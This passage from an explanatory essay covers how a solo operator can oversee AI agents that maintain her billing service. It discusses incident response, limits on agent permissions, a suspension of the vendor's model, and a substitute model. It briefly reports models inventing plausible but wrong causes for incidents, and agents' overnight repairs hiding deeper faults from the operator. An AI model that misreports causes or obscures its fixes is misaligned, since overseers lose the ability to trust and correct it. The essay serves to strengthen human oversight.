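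People can still do some of this work much better than automated systems. Fu and colleagues cite a test in which database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. The billing operator isn't a database administrator, but she could arrange in advance to hire one in an emergency.

An agent's diagnosis also needs checking. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) reports from his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic that Claude is excellent at reading logs but still struggles to tell a cause from a coincidence. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), models that worked from written incident reports often invented plausible causes. One attributed an incident to a general backend fault, but the actual cause was a change to the settings of a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers.

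Experts disagree about how much agents should do without a human. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond first and call a person only when they are stuck. Tane has founded a company based on this idea. Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs prefers to give AI read-only access during an incident. She says in an interview, *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), that enough power to make useful changes is also likely to be dangerous.

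Long's rule works best when an engineer is awake to use what the agent finds. If the billing operator is asleep, the agent could halt charges and withdraw the latest release, provided she has rehearsed both. Data repairs should wait until she wakes up.

### Practice for the incidents that remain

Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that engineers safely learn how a system behaves and fails by handling routine incidents. He applies Bainbridge's argument to AI that handles those incidents, and predicts that the average repair time will fall but complex incidents will take much longer to fix. This is plausible, but he gives no data for it. He also works at Rootly, which sells incident tools and helped create the kind of simulator he recommends.

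He takes aviation as his model. Modern turbine engines shut down in flight less than once in 100,000 hours, so a pilot may never experience a failure outside a simulator. Even so, US airline captains must complete training or pass a check every six months.

The billing operator never knew the code, so routine incidents might be her best chance to learn how the service fails. If agents fix everything overnight, she sees only a normal screen in the morning. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, describes how people's workarounds can hide the complications of a new technology, so that from a distance the system seems to run smoothly until something happens that nobody can handle. Agents' repairs could hide trouble in the same way. A weekly list of these repairs would help, since a part that agents fix every week probably has a deeper fault. Twice a year, she could also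 have someone break a copy of the service without warning so that she can practice halting charges, restoring data and writing to customers.

### When the maintainer is unavailable

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an order received on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's newest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July. Other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, remained available during the suspension. RANE (2026) reports that Fable 5 would pass some routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8 even after its return. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes a continuing risk that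 the government could switch the company's models off again.

An operator whose agents ran on Fable 5 would have lost the agents that maintained her system for 19 days, with almost no warning. Her billing service would have kept running, because finished code doesn't need the model that wrote it, but a product such as DrawSolve, which uses AI models to answer its customers, could have stopped. If no other model could maintain the system, she could freeze all changes, switch off any function that broke, and do that function's work by hand. A freeze avoids new bugs from her agents, but it doesn't protect her from changes in tax rates or from attackers who find weaknesses in outside components.

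She can find out beforehand how much she depends on one company's model. Every few months, she could have another company's model try to repair faults planted in a copy of the service, using the same documents and tests. In *Incident-Arena*, average pass rates ranged from 26% to 59% across ten models, so a substitute may be much worse. If the substitute can't repair the refund code, she has a good reason to simplify that code or buy the function from an established supplier. She could also keep a downloaded model, which is harder for anyone to withdraw but needs powerful computers and may be weaker.

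If the operator falls seriously ill, agents may merge 40 unsupervised changes a day for weeks. She could make their permission to merge expire unless she renews it every three days. Another person, perhaps her accountant, needs written instructions and enough access to halt charges and contact the gyms. That person doesn't have to understand the code but should have practiced the steps. The gyms should be able to download their members' plans and payment dates at any time, so that they can leave without her help. If the payment processor pays the gyms directly, their money won't be stuck in her account while she is in the hospital.

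### Whom the measures protect

Some of these measures prevent harm to gyms and their members, while others mainly protect the operator.

| Measure | Effect on customers | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions and charges | Prevent some harm and cap the rest | Fewer losses to repay |
| Staged release | Protects most customers by exposing a few | Smaller incidents |
| Backups | Save their records, but can't recall a leak or a payment | Keep the business alive |
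| Hand-checked samples | Find losses so that she can repay them | Cost time, and sometimes money |
| Spending limits on cloud and AI | None, or an interrupted service | Limit her bills |
| Substitute model | Keeps repairs coming | Keeps her in business |
| Data downloads and a second person | Let gyms carry on without her | Make it easier for customers to leave |
| Contract terms that limit her liability | Leave them with more of the loss | Protect her money |

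An operator who is short of time has an incentive to start with the safeguards that protect her own money. Gyms can't see most of these choices, but they can ask when she last restored a backup, who can stop charges if she is ill, and how many refunds she checked by hand last month.
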